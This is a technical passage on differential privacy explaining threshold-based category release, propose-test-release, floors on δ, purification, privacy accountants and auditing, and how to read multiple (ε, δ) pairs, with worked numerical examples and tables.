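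A better method would not save many of the lost categories. An empty category must never appear, so a category with one person can appear with probability at most δ, and one with two people with probability at most δ(1 + e^ε). The group formula gives the limits for larger categories. Desfontaines and colleagues give a mechanism that reaches the limit at every size. For δ = 10⁻¹² and ε = 1, it publishes a category of 20 people about once in 3,500 runs, compared with once in 5,600 for Laplace noise. Under a pure guarantee, where δ = 0, the limit is zero at every size, so no category can be published.

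That impossibility depends on the list containing only real categories. If the analyst can accept some false ones, and the set of possible categories is finite, adding noise to every possible category and then applying the threshold gives a pure guarantee. For example, there are about 209 billion strings of eight letters. At ε = 1 and a threshold of 27.9, about the same threshold that δ = 10⁻¹² requires, this method publishes a string nobody typed in about one of every 13 runs. For strings of thirty letters, the threshold has to be about 97 to keep the average number of false strings at one. Software can simulate the process without listing every string.

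Google's *Partition Selection (Truncated Geometric Thresholding)*, the documentation for its open-source library, describes a close approximation to the optimal mechanism. The mechanism adds noise of bounded size, so an empty category can never pass the threshold. Bounding the noise creates its own floor on δ. If the noise on a headcount is at most 14, a published count of 1,015 is possible when the true count is 1,001 but impossible when it is 1,000.

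A noisy threshold does not guarantee a minimum group size, as *DPSQL+* (2026), a paper on a library for private database queries, points out. At a threshold of 14.1 and ε = 1, a category of 10 people appears in about 0.8% of runs. *DPSQL+* therefore checks the exact count as well as the noisy one. Even with the exact check, one person can still decide whether a category can appear. If the rule requires at least 10 people, that is the tenth person, so with Laplace noise the threshold has to rise from 14.1 to 23.1 to keep δ at 10⁻⁶.

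Thresholds rise much faster when people contribute to many categories. Splitting ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ evenly over ten categories per person gives a threshold of 155. Desfontaines and colleagues recommend splitting the budget for up to three categories per person and using Gaussian noise for four or more. Harrison and Manurangsi (2026) prove in *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* that when people can contribute to two or more categories, no single mechanism is best for every dataset, at least when ε is large enough and δ small enough. They also design a replacement for Gaussian noise that publishes more categories when the analyst does not need the counts.

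### Where the one-over-n argument is literal

If a million people each type a different answer into a survey, a threshold mechanism with δ = 10⁻⁶ publishes each answer independently with probability one in a million, so on average it exposes one person's answer. This is the random-release mechanism that motivates the 1/n rule.

The nδ estimate assumes that leaks are independent, as Desfontaines notes in *Almost differential privacy*. They are independent here because each category gets its own noise. With noise set for ε = ln 3 and a threshold of 15, nδ is about 0.1 for a million people.

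The relevant n is the number of people who are alone in their category. If only 2% of the million people give a unique answer, the average number of leaks falls to 0.02. Leaks also vary in what they reveal. The answer "ultramarine" in a survey of favourite colours shows only that somebody typed it, while a search query may contain the person's name.

For the Gaussian mechanism, which exposes nobody for certain, nδ is only an upper bound.

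### Propose-test-release

Some statistics usually change little when one person's data changes, but occasionally change a lot. The median income of a large town is normally stable. But if 501 residents earn 90,000 and 500 earn 30,000, changing one income can move the median by 60,000. Noise large enough to hide that change would make every release useless.

*Propose-test-release*, which Dwork and Lei introduced in 2009, lets an analyst add less noise when the data allow it. The analyst proposes a bound b on how much one person's data can change the statistic. The mechanism then calculates how many people's data would have to change for the bound to fail, and adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to that number. If the result exceeds ln(1/(2δ))/ε, the mechanism publishes the statistic with Laplace noise of scale b/ε. Otherwise it refuses to answer.

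When the bound fails, the true distance is zero, and the noise lets the dataset pass the test with probability δ. When the bound holds, the test and the release each use ε of the privacy budget, so the procedure satisfies (2ε, δ)-differential privacy. The cutoff is the category threshold minus one. At ε = 1, a dataset must be about 13 changes away from one where the bound fails to have an even chance of an answer at δ = 10⁻⁶, and about 27 changes away at δ = 10⁻¹².

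In the town with 1,001 residents, a proposed bound of 100 gives noise of scale 100 at ε = 1. If the dataset wrongly passes the test, the published median is near either 90,000 or 30,000, and the privacy loss is about 600. The curve therefore cannot drop appreciably below δ until ε is near 600, so in practice δ is a floor. Gomez and colleagues list the full privacy-loss curve of propose-test-release as an open question.

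### Floors add up

When k mechanisms with independent noise run on the same data, an attacker needs only one of them to leak. If each has floor δ, the floor of the whole series is 1 − (1 − δ)^k, which is close to kδ when δ is small. Kairouz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, k mechanisms that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private have exactly this total δ at a total ε of kε, and a larger total δ at any smaller total ε.

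If a company publishes popular search queries every week with δ = 10⁻⁶, its total δ over a year is at least 5.2 × 10⁻⁵, however large ε is. To keep the yearly total at 10⁻⁶, each release needs δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which at ε = 1 raises the threshold for publishing a query from 14.1 to 18.1.

Adding Gaussian releases does not change the smallest possible δ. For example, if a database query selects its categories by a threshold and then adds Gaussian noise to their totals, the threshold sets the smallest δ for the whole query.

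The accounting method can also create an apparent floor. If analysts assign each of 1,000 Gaussian releases its own (ε, δ) pair with δ = 10⁻⁹ and add up the pairs, the total δ is at least 10⁻⁶ at every ε, even though the actual δ of the series keeps falling toward zero as ε grows. Using a privacy accountant avoids this.

### No Gaussian equivalent

μ gives the whole curve of a Gaussian mechanism, but a published (ε, δ) pair cannot in general be converted into a μ. Gomez and colleagues prove that for every ε and every δ above zero, some mechanism satisfies (ε, δ) but does not meet the Gaussian standard for any finite μ.

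Leaky randomised response fails the Gaussian standard however large μ is. An attacker who guesses "yes" only when the output reveals a true "yes" never guesses "yes" wrongly, and guesses it with probability δ when the truth is "yes". Under the Gaussian standard, an attacker can avoid every wrong "yes" only by never guessing "yes". Thresholded lists of categories fail the standard for the same reason.

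A pure guarantee gives a finite μ = −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^ε + 1)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For ε = 1, μ is 1.23. This is a loose summary of the guarantee, because a Gaussian mechanism with that μ has an ε of about 6 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

### Purification: removing δ by adding noise to the output

An organisation can sometimes remove δ altogether by randomising the output once more before publishing it. The aim is to make every output possible under every dataset, so that none can settle whether a person is in the data. Huang and Canonne describe an old method for mechanisms with k possible outputs. With probability η, the organisation discards the true output and publishes one of the k at random. Every output then has probability at least η/k under every dataset, so the additive δ is at most δk/η times that probability. The result is a pure guarantee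 with

ε′ = ln(e^ε + δk/η).

For a yes-or-no output with ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and η = 1%, ε rises only to 1.00007. For a choice among a million candidates, it rises to 4.63, or only to 1.00004 if the original mechanism has δ = 10⁻¹². The method reduces accuracy because it gives a random answer 1% of the time. It works well when δ is far below η/k, where k is the number of possible outputs.

*Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to outputs made of d numbers within a bounded region. With a small probability ω, its algorithm replaces the output with a random point in the region. It then adds Laplace noise to every number, with a scale proportional to (δ/2ω)^(1/d)/ε′, where the analyst chooses ε′. The result has a pure guarantee of ε + ε′.

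The exponent 1/d comes from how volume scales with radius in d dimensions. The original mechanism may put probability δ on a single point that the neighbouring dataset can never produce. The random points spread probability ω over the whole region, so a ball around that point needs a radius of order (δ/ω)^(1/d) to contain probability δ. The Laplace noise has to cover that distance. Lin and colleagues give an example showing that this step of the proof is nearly tight.

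Releasing one number between 0 and 1 with δ = 10⁻⁶, ω = 1% and ε′ = 0.1 requires extra noise of scale 0.004. Releasing ten numbers in a region of width 1, with the same ω and ε′, requires a scale of about 7.5 even when δ = 10⁻¹², which is too much for the result to be useful. For models trained with DP-SGD, Lin and colleagues set δ to 2ω/(16Cdn²)^d, where C is the region's width, d is the number of parameters, n is the number of people and ω = 1/n². With ten parameters, 10,000 people and C = 1, δ is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁰.

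The original mechanism can reach such a small δ because its noise grows only with the square root of ln(1/δ). At ε = 1 for a single release, going from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ takes only about five times as much Gaussian noise. But ln(1/δ) now grows in proportion to d, so the error in training grows like d/(nε) instead of √(d · ln(1/δ))/(nε). Up to logarithmic factors, this is the best error that any pure mechanism can achieve for training problems whose error function is convex (bowl-shaped). The new method is faster, taking about n² operations, while the earlier pure method with the same accuracy needed at least on the order of d⁴n³.

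Lin and colleagues also give a version for finite sets of outputs, which requires δ < ε^d/(2d)^(3d), where d is the number of binary digits needed to number the outputs. For a million candidates and ε = 1, δ must be below about 10⁻⁹⁶. The older method allows a much larger δ. With δ = 10⁻¹⁴ and a one-in-a-million chance of a random answer, it raises ε only from 1 to about 1.004.

Purification removes the floor on δ in propose-test-release, and Lin and colleagues believe theirs is the first method to do so. Their version satisfies a pure guarantee of 3ε but adds an error term of order d^(3/2)/ε². Purification cannot remove the floor for lists of categories drawn from an unlimited set of possible strings, because any method with a pure guarantee would have to publish categories that nobody in the data belongs to, or publish none.

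## How is the curve computed, and can a tiny δ be trusted?

DP-SGD training does not use δ. A separate calculation gives ε at a chosen δ from the noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps. The exact curve of a run with thousands of steps has no simple formula, so privacy accountants compute a bound or an approximation. Different accountants can therefore give different values of ε for the same run at the same δ.

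Ponomareva and colleagues give an example with a million training examples, batches of 5,000 (q = 0.005), noise equal to the clipping limit and δ = 10⁻⁶. Their figures are in the two middle rows of the table. The top row applies an older conversion formula to the same run, and the bottom row uses the normal approximation from the central limit theorem.

| Method | ε after one pass (200 steps) | ε after 100 passes (20,000 steps) |
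|---|---|---|
| Moments, older conversion | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Moments, improved conversion | 1.2 | 4.95 |
| Numerical | 0.59 | 4.62 |
| Normal approximation | 0.37 | 4.5 |

Every row describes the same model with the same privacy and assumes Poisson sampling. The moment methods give valid guarantees but overstate ε. The normal approximation understates ε, so it should not be reported as a guarantee. Steinke notes that the general error bound for the central limit theorem would add an error of order 1/√k to δ after k steps. For 20,000 steps, that error is about 0.007, ignoring constants, which is thousands of times larger than the δ of 10⁻⁶.

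### Bounding the moments

Abadi and colleagues introduced the *moments accountant* in their 2016 paper applying DP-SGD to deep learning. A *moment* here is the average of e^(t · loss) for some positive number t. The losses of separate steps add, so their moments multiply. The moment for 1,000 identical steps is therefore the moment for one step raised to the thousandth power, and it takes no longer to compute than the moment for ten steps.

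A moment also limits δ. Recall that δ(ε) is the average of the weight max(0, 1 − e^(ε − loss)). For any t, the function c · e^(t · loss) is at least as large as this weight at every possible loss, provided that c is large enough. Calculus gives the smallest such c:

c = e^(−εt) · t^t / (t + 1)^(t+1).

Averaging both functions shows that δ is at most c times the moment. For Gaussian noise the moment is e^(t(t+1)ρ), where ρ = μ²/2. Zero-concentrated differential privacy requires that no moment exceed this value, whatever the mechanism. Writing λ for t + 1 and solving for ε gives

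ε = ρλ + ln(1 − 1/λ) − ln(λδ)/(λ − 1).

This is the tighter conversion that Terada and colleagues give, and Steinke proves it. It holds for every λ above 1, so an accountant tries many values and keeps the smallest ε. For ρ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶:

| λ | ρλ | ln(1 − 1/λ) | −ln(λδ)/(λ − 1) | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.22 | 3.05 | 3.33 |
| 11.65 | 1.17 | −0.09 | 1.07 | 2.14 |
| 20 | 2.00 | −0.05 | 0.57 | 2.52 |

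The minimum is 2.14, compared with 2.45 from the square-root rule. If the mechanism simply adds Gaussian noise, the exact value is 1.99, so the conversion overstates ε by about 7%. This gap arises because c · e^(t · loss) equals the weight at only one point, here about 0.09 above ε, and exceeds it everywhere else.

Sampled steps do not have the moments of plain Gaussian noise, so a single ρ describes them poorly. *Rényi differential privacy*, which Mironov proposed in 2017, instead keeps a separate bound R(λ) for each order λ. R(λ) replaces ρλ in the formula. Early accountants used the looser conversion R(λ) + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1). According to Ponomareva and colleagues, Asoodeh and colleagues found an optimal conversion in 2020. Two papers that both cite "Rényi accounting" may therefore use different formulas.

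### Why short runs suffer most

In the one-pass example, the moment method doubles ε, from 0.59 to 1.2. At order 10, the 200 steps contribute 0.06 to ε and the conversion contributes 1.17, for a total of 1.23. A higher order would reduce the conversion's contribution, but at order 11 the steps' contribution jumps to 0.87 and the total rises to 1.92. Extreme losses dominate high moments, and sampling barely reduces those losses. The best order is slightly above 10, and nearly all of the resulting ε comes from the conversion.

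After 100 passes, the best order is about 6 and the overstatement is only 7%, the same as for plain Gaussian noise. By then, the total loss is close to normally distributed.

*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports ε for its training runs under both numerical and Rényi accountants, with δ set to a tenth of 1/n. Runs with a numerical ε of 1, 4.23 and 8 have a Rényi ε of 1.46, 5.32 and 9.83, and the paper attributes almost all of the difference to the conversion. In *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification* (2023), recomputing ε with a numerical accountant lowered it only slightly.

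Numerical accountants may not always give the smallest ε. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (2026) compares a new Rényi accountant with numerical ones on runs of 250 to 64,000 steps, at δ = 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸. It reports that the new accountant gives a smaller ε in some settings, and that its advantage generally grows with the number of steps. A valid bound cannot lie below the exact curve for the same pair of output distributions, so the improvement must come from looseness in the numerical result or from a more precise description of the run.

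### Adding up losses on a grid

Numerical accountants work with the whole distribution of the privacy loss. Suppose someone answers the randomised-response question twice, with fresh coins each time. Each answer has a loss of ln 3 with probability 3/4 and −ln 3 with probability 1/4. The total loss is 2 ln 3 with probability 9/16, zero with probability 6/16 and −2 ln 3 with probability 1/16. At ε = ln 3, only the first total exceeds ε, and its weight is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, so δ is exactly 9/16 × 2/3 = 0.375.

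Combining two distributions in this way is called *convolution*. For DP-SGD, the loss of a step can take a continuous range of values, so the accountant first replaces its distribution with one on a grid of evenly spaced points. It then convolves in one more copy of this distribution for each further step and computes δ(ε) from the result using the weighted average.

Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019), in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, sped this up with the fast Fourier transform, which turns a thousand-fold convolution into raising each number in a list to the thousandth power. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, showed that a much coarser grid is enough, so computing time grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

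Their method has explicit error limits. In one experiment, with q = 0.001, noise of 0.8 times the clipping limit and δ = 10⁻⁷, they allowed an error of 0.1 in ε and of δ/1000 in δ. The true δ at any ε is therefore at most the computed δ at ε − 0.1, plus 10⁻¹⁰. A developer who wants a guarantee has to report this upper limit, not the central estimate. In the same experiment, the Rényi accountant substantially overestimated ε and the normal approximation substantially underestimated it.

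For 1,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁶, the same error settings require a grid spacing of about 0.0009. A grid covering losses from −10 to 10 then has about 21,500 points, which a laptop can handle easily.

### How numerical errors enter δ

**Rounding to the grid.** *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020) points out that rounding the privacy loss up to the next grid point gives an upper bound on δ, and rounding down gives a lower bound. But the error accumulates over steps. At a grid spacing of 0.0009, rounding up adds about 0.00045 to the loss per step on average, or 0.45 over 1,000 steps. Gopi and colleagues instead shift the rounded distribution to correct its mean, so that errors from separate steps mostly cancel, and add a margin for the remaining error.

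In *Connect the Dots*, Doroshenko, Ghazi and colleagues (2022) kept a strict upper bound with much less error. The exact privacy-loss curve is convex when plotted against e^ε, so a straight line between two of its points never falls below it. Their method computes the exact δ of one step at each grid point and joins the points with straight lines. They prove that no other upper bound on the same grid is closer to the true curve.

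**Cutting off large losses.** The grid is finite, and the losses beyond its end matter most for a tiny δ. The Fourier transform also treats the grid as a circle. On a grid from −10 to 10, a total loss of 10.5 reappears at −9.5, where it contributes nothing to δ, and if this happened often, the accountant would understate δ. Gopi and colleagues prove that, for a mechanism with an (ε, δ) guarantee, the loss is more than ε + 2 from zero with probability at most 4δ/3. They use this to choose a grid wide enough that the lost probability fits within the error limit. *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy* (2026), which covers a different setting, also divides the numerical error into truncation, discretisation and wrap-around, each of which adds its own term to δ.

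**Infinite losses.** Some mechanisms have a floor, which is a positive probability of infinite privacy loss. A grid cannot hold an infinite loss, so accountants track this probability separately. The algorithm in *Tight Differential Privacy for Discrete-Valued Mechanisms and for the Subsampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) adds the combined floor of all the steps to δ at every ε. The basic moment method cannot handle these mechanisms, because an infinite loss with any positive probability makes every moment infinite.

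An accountant can also avoid underestimating δ by assigning infinite privacy loss to the probability it cuts off. This puts a lower limit on the computed δ that the mechanism itself does not have. If the cut removes 10⁻¹² at each of 1,000 steps, the computed δ never falls below about 10⁻⁹, however large ε is.

### Where numerical accountants stop working

Computers normally store numbers to about 15 or 16 significant digits. When an accountant adds up about 10,000 grid points, each with an error of around 10⁻¹⁵, the total error can reach 10⁻¹¹. Gopi and colleagues' software therefore accepts only values of δ above 10⁻¹⁰. When they compared it with the exact Gaussian curve, its upper and lower bounds stopped being meaningful below 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Their proof does not cover this arithmetic error, so at such small δ the computed upper bound may be too low.

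Chua and colleagues ran into a related problem with 1,000 steps of Poisson sampling and noise of 0.8 times the clipping limit. At ε = 1, their numerical bound on δ was 9.9 × 10⁻⁹, about 3,400 times smaller than the Rényi bound of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. At ε = 4, where δ is far smaller, the numerical bound was larger than the Rényi bound, which they attribute to numerical instability. With slightly more noise, the numerical bound also seemed to stop falling once ε passed 1, when it should have kept falling.

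These limits matter for some of the δ values organisations choose. VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is barely above the cutoff in Gopi and colleagues' software. For a million people, 1/n² is 10⁻¹², which is below the cutoff.

Moment methods have no such problem, because they work with the logarithm of δ. For plain Gaussian noise with ρ = 0.1, their relative error also shrinks as δ gets smaller. The moment bound can be looser for sampled runs, but it stays valid. If δ is large enough for the numerical bound to be reliable, an accountant can compute both bounds and report the smaller one.

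### What experiments can check

Experiments generally cannot confirm a δ of one in a million. Suppose a mechanism might publish someone's record with a small probability p. After N runs without a leak, a tester can rule out p with 95% confidence only if (1 − p)^N is at most 0.05. This takes about three million runs for p = 10⁻⁶ and about 30 billion for p = 10⁻¹⁰. With DP-SGD, every run means training a model from scratch. The tester also has to know which kind of leak to look for, since three million runs without one kind do not rule out another.

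Experiments are better at refuting a claim than at confirming it. If the mechanism leaks a record once in a thousand runs, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak in 3,000 runs.

*Privacy auditing* looks for such contradictions by attacking the mechanism. The auditor runs it many times with a certain person's data and many times without, guesses each time whether the data was included, and measures the true and false positive rates. Rearranging the definition of the (ε, δ) guarantee gives

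ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate).

With rates of 64% and 5%, ε must be at least 2.5. Changing δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ makes no visible difference to this bound, so we can learn almost nothing about δ from an audit of this kind. The number of runs also limits the ε that an audit can demonstrate. Even if an attack guesses correctly in all 1,000 runs with the person and all 1,000 without, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so the audit cannot establish an ε above about 5.8.

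Auditing can find mistakes. Suppose a developer claims μ = 1, but a bug halves the noise, so the true μ is 2. At a false positive rate of 5%, an attacker should find at most 26% of the people who are in the data, but can find 64%. A hundred runs with a given person and a hundred without are enough to expose the difference, even after allowing for chance in both rates.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better attack might have succeeded. The strongest audits let the attacker choose the entire training dataset, even an unrealistic one. Gomez and colleagues report that the results of numerical accountants nearly match those of such audits, and conclude that one can treat the accountants as exact up to arithmetic precision. The audits support this for error rates large enough to measure, but they cannot test the part of the curve where δ is 10⁻⁶ or less. If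 a bug made a Gaussian mechanism also publish a person's record once in a million runs, the attacker's success rates would change by about one in a million, and no practical audit would detect it. Confidence in a tiny δ therefore has to come from the proof, and from checking that the code does what the proof assumes.

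## What do several (ε, δ) pairs for one mechanism tell a reader?

A privacy accountant computes a whole privacy-loss curve, so a report can list any number of (ε, δ) pairs from it. For example, a health agency might publish one headcount with Gaussian noise and μ = 1, and list the pairs (2, 0.021), (4.38, 10⁻⁵) and (6.55, 10⁻¹⁰). All three hold at once for the same count and the same draw of noise, so neither the agency adding the noise nor a reader has to choose among them.

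Adding the three ε's would also be wrong, because composition combines the privacy losses of separate outputs and here there is only one output. Their sum, 12.93, does not measure the privacy loss. Listing another pair causes no further privacy loss, because the agency calculates it from the noise level without using the data.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, written largely by Census Bureau staff, calls the (ε, δ) guarantee a continuum. It likens articles that consider only a single point on it to "trying to understand an elephant by studying a single hair on its tail".

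The (ε, δ) pairs in a table of experimental results can come from different mechanisms. The CIFAR-10 classifiers trained from scratch reached 56.8%, 65.9%, 73.5% and 81.4% accuracy at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8, all with δ = 10⁻⁵. Each of the four models came from a separate training run with its own privacy curve. A curve has only one smallest ε at each δ, so two different ε's at the same δ must come from different mechanisms, or from two accounting methods of which one is looser. Along a single curve, δ never rises as ε rises, but pairs from different mechanisms can follow that pattern too, so a report needs to state which pairs belong to the same run.

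If someone published all four classifiers, their privacy losses would combine. According to the conversion table of Gomez and colleagues, Gaussian mechanisms that just meet the four pairs have μ = 0.27, 0.50, 0.92 and 1.67. Together they have a μ of about 2, the square root of the sum of the squares, which corresponds to an ε of about 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

### What each pair implies about an attacker

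An (ε, δ) pair limits an attacker's true positive rate to the smaller of e^ε · α + δ and 1 − e^−ε · (1 − α − δ), where α is the false positive rate. For example, an attacker targeting the agency's headcount might accept α = 1%.

- For (4.38, 10⁻⁵), e^ε is about 80, so the cap is 80 × 0.01, or 0.80.
- For (6.55, 10⁻¹⁰), e^ε is about 700 and the first expression is above 1. The second gives 1 − 0.99/700, or 0.999.
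- For (2, 0.021), e^ε is 7.39, and the cap is 0.074 + 0.021 = 0.095.

With Gaussian noise at μ = 1, an attacker can find at most 9.2% of the people who are in the data. The two pairs with a conventional δ give much looser limits, 80% for one and nearly 100% for the other. The most informative of the three pairs has a δ that nobody would report as the main value.

The table repeats the calculation for six points on the same curve and three false positive rates.

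| Pair | Cap at α = 0.1% | Cap at α = 1% | Cap at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.383) | 38.4% | 39.3% | 48.3% |
| (1, 0.127) | 13.0% | 15.4% | 39.9% |
| (2, 0.021) | 2.8% | 9.5% | 76.0% |
| (3, 0.0015) | 2.2% | 20.2% | 95.5% |
| (4.38, 10⁻⁵) | 8.0% | 80% | 98.9% |
| (6.55, 10⁻¹⁰) | 70% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Lowest cap in the column | 2.2% | 9.5% | 39.9% |
| True maximum | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.9% |

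All the pairs hold at once, so all their caps do too, and the reader can use the lowest cap at each false positive rate. That cap comes from a different pair in each column. With six pairs, the lowest cap is already close to the true maximum, and with every pair on the curve it equals the maximum.

Each pair's cap equals the true maximum at one low false positive rate and, by symmetry, at one very high one. For μ = 1, the low rate is 1% for the pair of about (1.83, 0.030). For (4.38, 10⁻⁵) it is about one in two million, where the best attacker finds about five in 100,000 of the people in the data. For (6.55, 10⁻¹⁰) it is about one in a trillion. A pair with a tiny δ therefore gives a tight cap on attackers who almost never make a false accusation, and a very loose one on other attackers. If a report already gives (4.38, 10⁻⁵), adding (6.55, 10⁻¹⁰) lowers the cap at low false positive rates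 only when the rate is below about one in 60 million.

Someone who knows nothing about the mechanism still needs the pair with the tiny δ. A mechanism that publishes 2.1% of all records, or 21,000 out of a million, could satisfy (2, 0.021). The pair (6.55, 10⁻¹⁰) rules that out, because it limits the chance of exposing any given person with certainty to one in ten billion. Both pairs are needed to show that the mechanism almost never exposes anyone outright and that an attacker with a 1% false positive rate finds at most 9.5% of the people in the data.

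Kulynych's blog post *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!* makes the same point with a Gaussian mechanism that has ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. That pair alone would allow an attacker to get both error rates down to about 12%. But the mechanism has μ of about 0.5, so the attacker can only get both down to about 40%, not far from the 50% of a coin flip.

### Filling in the curve between the pairs

A reader with a few pairs may want a guarantee at some ε in between. Plotted against e^ε, every point on the straight line between two valid pairs is also valid. To see why, let p be the probability of some set of outputs with a certain person in the data, and p′ its probability without them. Two pairs give

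p ≤ e^ε₁ · p′ + δ₁ and p ≤ e^ε₂ · p′ + δ₂.

A weighted average of the two inequalities, with weight w on the second, is

p ≤ ((1 − w) · e^ε₁ + w · e^ε₂) · p′ + (1 − w) · δ₁ + w · δ₂,

which is another (ε, δ) guarantee.

A reader who has the pairs (2, 0.021) and (4.38, 10⁻⁵) can bound δ at ε = 3 with the straight line between them, plotting δ against e^ε. At ε = 3, e^ε is 20.1, which is 17.5% of the way from 7.4 to 80, so the line gives a δ of about 0.017. The true value for μ = 1 is 0.0015. The bound is much tighter when the pairs are closer together. With exact points at ε = 2.9 and 3.1, the line gives 0.0016.

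Doroshenko and colleagues use this "connect the dots" method inside an accountant, with many closely spaced points. Beyond the last point there is nothing to connect to, so δ stays at its last value. They also show how to build two output distributions whose curve is exactly the connected one. A mechanism with those two distributions has the same points, so someone who knows only the points cannot certify a lower δ.

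The construction uses the bends in the line to find the distributions. For the randomised response survey, δ plotted against e^ε falls with slope −1/4 until e^ε reaches 3 and is zero from there on. The slope changes by 1/4 at this bend, and 1/4 is the probability of a reported "yes" when the true answer is "no". Multiplying by e^ε = 3 gives 3/4, the probability of a reported "yes" when the true answer is "yes". If the line has more bends, the same rule gives one output per bend, with a privacy loss equal to the ε there. The δ at the last point becomes the probability of an infinite loss.

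Interpolating between known (ε, δ) pairs does not improve any cap on an attacker, because each interpolated pair is an average of two guarantees the reader already has, and its cap is never lower than the smaller of their two caps. The interpolated curve is useful for composition, which needs a complete distribution of the privacy loss.

Doroshenko and colleagues prove that, unlike upper bounds, lower bounds on δ have in general no best choice for a given set of ε values. Their accountant still computes a good lower bound, because the gap between the upper and lower curves shows how far a reported δ could be above the true value.

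### Composing pairs and composing curves

Suppose the agency publishes a second headcount of the same people, again with μ = 1 and fresh noise. Each release satisfies (4.38, 10⁻⁵), and adding the pairs gives about (8.75, 2 × 10⁻⁵). The two releases together are a Gaussian mechanism with μ = √2, whose exact ε at δ = 2 × 10⁻⁵ is about 6.3. The difference between the summed ε and the exact ε grows with each further release.

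| Releases with μ = 1 | Total δ | ε from adding pairs | Exact ε at the same δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.75 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 43.8 | 16.1 |

A better rule for adding pairs would hardly help. The worst mechanism that satisfies (4.38, 10⁻⁵) is leaky randomised response, whose privacy loss is 4.38 in nearly 99% of runs. Two such mechanisms have a total loss of 8.75 in about 97.5% of runs, so any rule that starts from the pairs has to allow for a loss that large. With Gaussian noise, the loss averages 0.5 for one release and 1 for two, and the total for two exceeds 8.75 only about twice in 100 million runs. The agency discarded this information when it reduced each curve to one pair.

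Doroshenko and colleagues note that when mechanisms with different (ε, δ) pairs are combined, computing the exact combined guarantee from the pairs alone is #P-complete. Nobody knows a fast exact method for any counting problem in this class.

Composing curves avoids both problems. If each mechanism's curve lies on or below the curve of some pair of distributions, the combined mechanism's curve lies on or below the curve for independent draws from all those pairs. This holds even if the analyst chooses each mechanism after seeing earlier outputs, as long as the bounding curve for each step covers every choice the analyst could make. An accountant can therefore convolve the connected-dots distributions and read off an (ε, δ) pair at the end.

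### Comparing mechanisms by ε

Ranking mechanisms by ε can give the wrong order when their δ's differ, even if every reported number is correct. A Gaussian mechanism with (8, 10⁻⁹) has μ = 1.26, while one with (6, 10⁻⁵) has μ = 1.31, so the first is slightly more private despite its larger ε. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best attacker finds 14.3% of the people in the first mechanism's data and 15.5% of those in the second's. The order is the same at every false positive rate, because the trade-off curves of two Gaussian mechanisms never cross. When both are restated at δ = 10⁻⁵, their ε's are about 5.7 and 6, which gives the correct order.

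Many papers set δ from the number of people in the dataset, so ε changes with n even if the protection does not. Suppose a town of 10,000 and a country of 100 million each publish a headcount with μ = 1 and set δ = 1/n. The town reports ε = 3.80 and the country reports 5.78, though residents of both have the same protection against an attacker. Equal values of ε can also go with different protection. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers both have results at ε = 8, with δ = 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁷ respectively. A Gaussian mechanism that just meets the first pair would have μ = 1.67, and one that just meets the second would have μ of about 1.52.

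An author can also choose a large δ to make ε look smaller, as Near and Darais warn. But a very small δ, chosen out of caution, makes ordinary attacks look far more effective than they are. Terada and colleagues show this for a Gaussian mechanism with a noise variance of 2, where one person changes the result by 1. As δ falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁴, the reported ε rises from 3.31 to 5.43. For an attacker with a 1% false positive rate, the pair's upper bound on the true positive rate rises from 27% to 99.6%, while the actual maximum stays at 5.3%.

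Using the same δ everywhere fixes these three errors, but it does not make ε a complete ranking, because the curves of different mechanisms can cross. Terada and colleagues compare the Gaussian mechanism above with Laplace noise of the same variance:

| False positive rate | Best attack, Laplace noise | Best attack, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.3% |
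| 25% | 63.2% | 51.3% |
| 50% | 81.6% | 76.0% |

Laplace noise protects better than Gaussian noise against an attacker who wants few false positives, but worse against one who tolerates many. People usually report (1, 0) for Laplace noise and (4.49, 10⁻¹⁰) for Gaussian noise, so a reader would conclude that Laplace noise is better at every false-positive rate in the table. If they instead reported the smallest valid μ for each, 1.03 and 0.71, a reader would conclude that Gaussian noise is better at every rate, which is wrong in the first three rows.

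The privacy curves of two mechanisms can cross at a shared (ε, δ) pair. One Gaussian step with μ = 1 on a secret 1% sample and an unsampled Gaussian release with μ of about 0.104 both satisfy (0.43, 4.7 × 10⁻⁷). At δ = 10⁻¹², the sampled step has the larger ε, 2.08 compared with about 0.67. At the other end of the curve, the unsampled release is worse, because the largest possible gap between an attacker's true and false positive rates is 4.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the sampled step. The sampled step leaks very little in most runs and a lot in a few, and a pair with a tiny δ reflects mainly those few.

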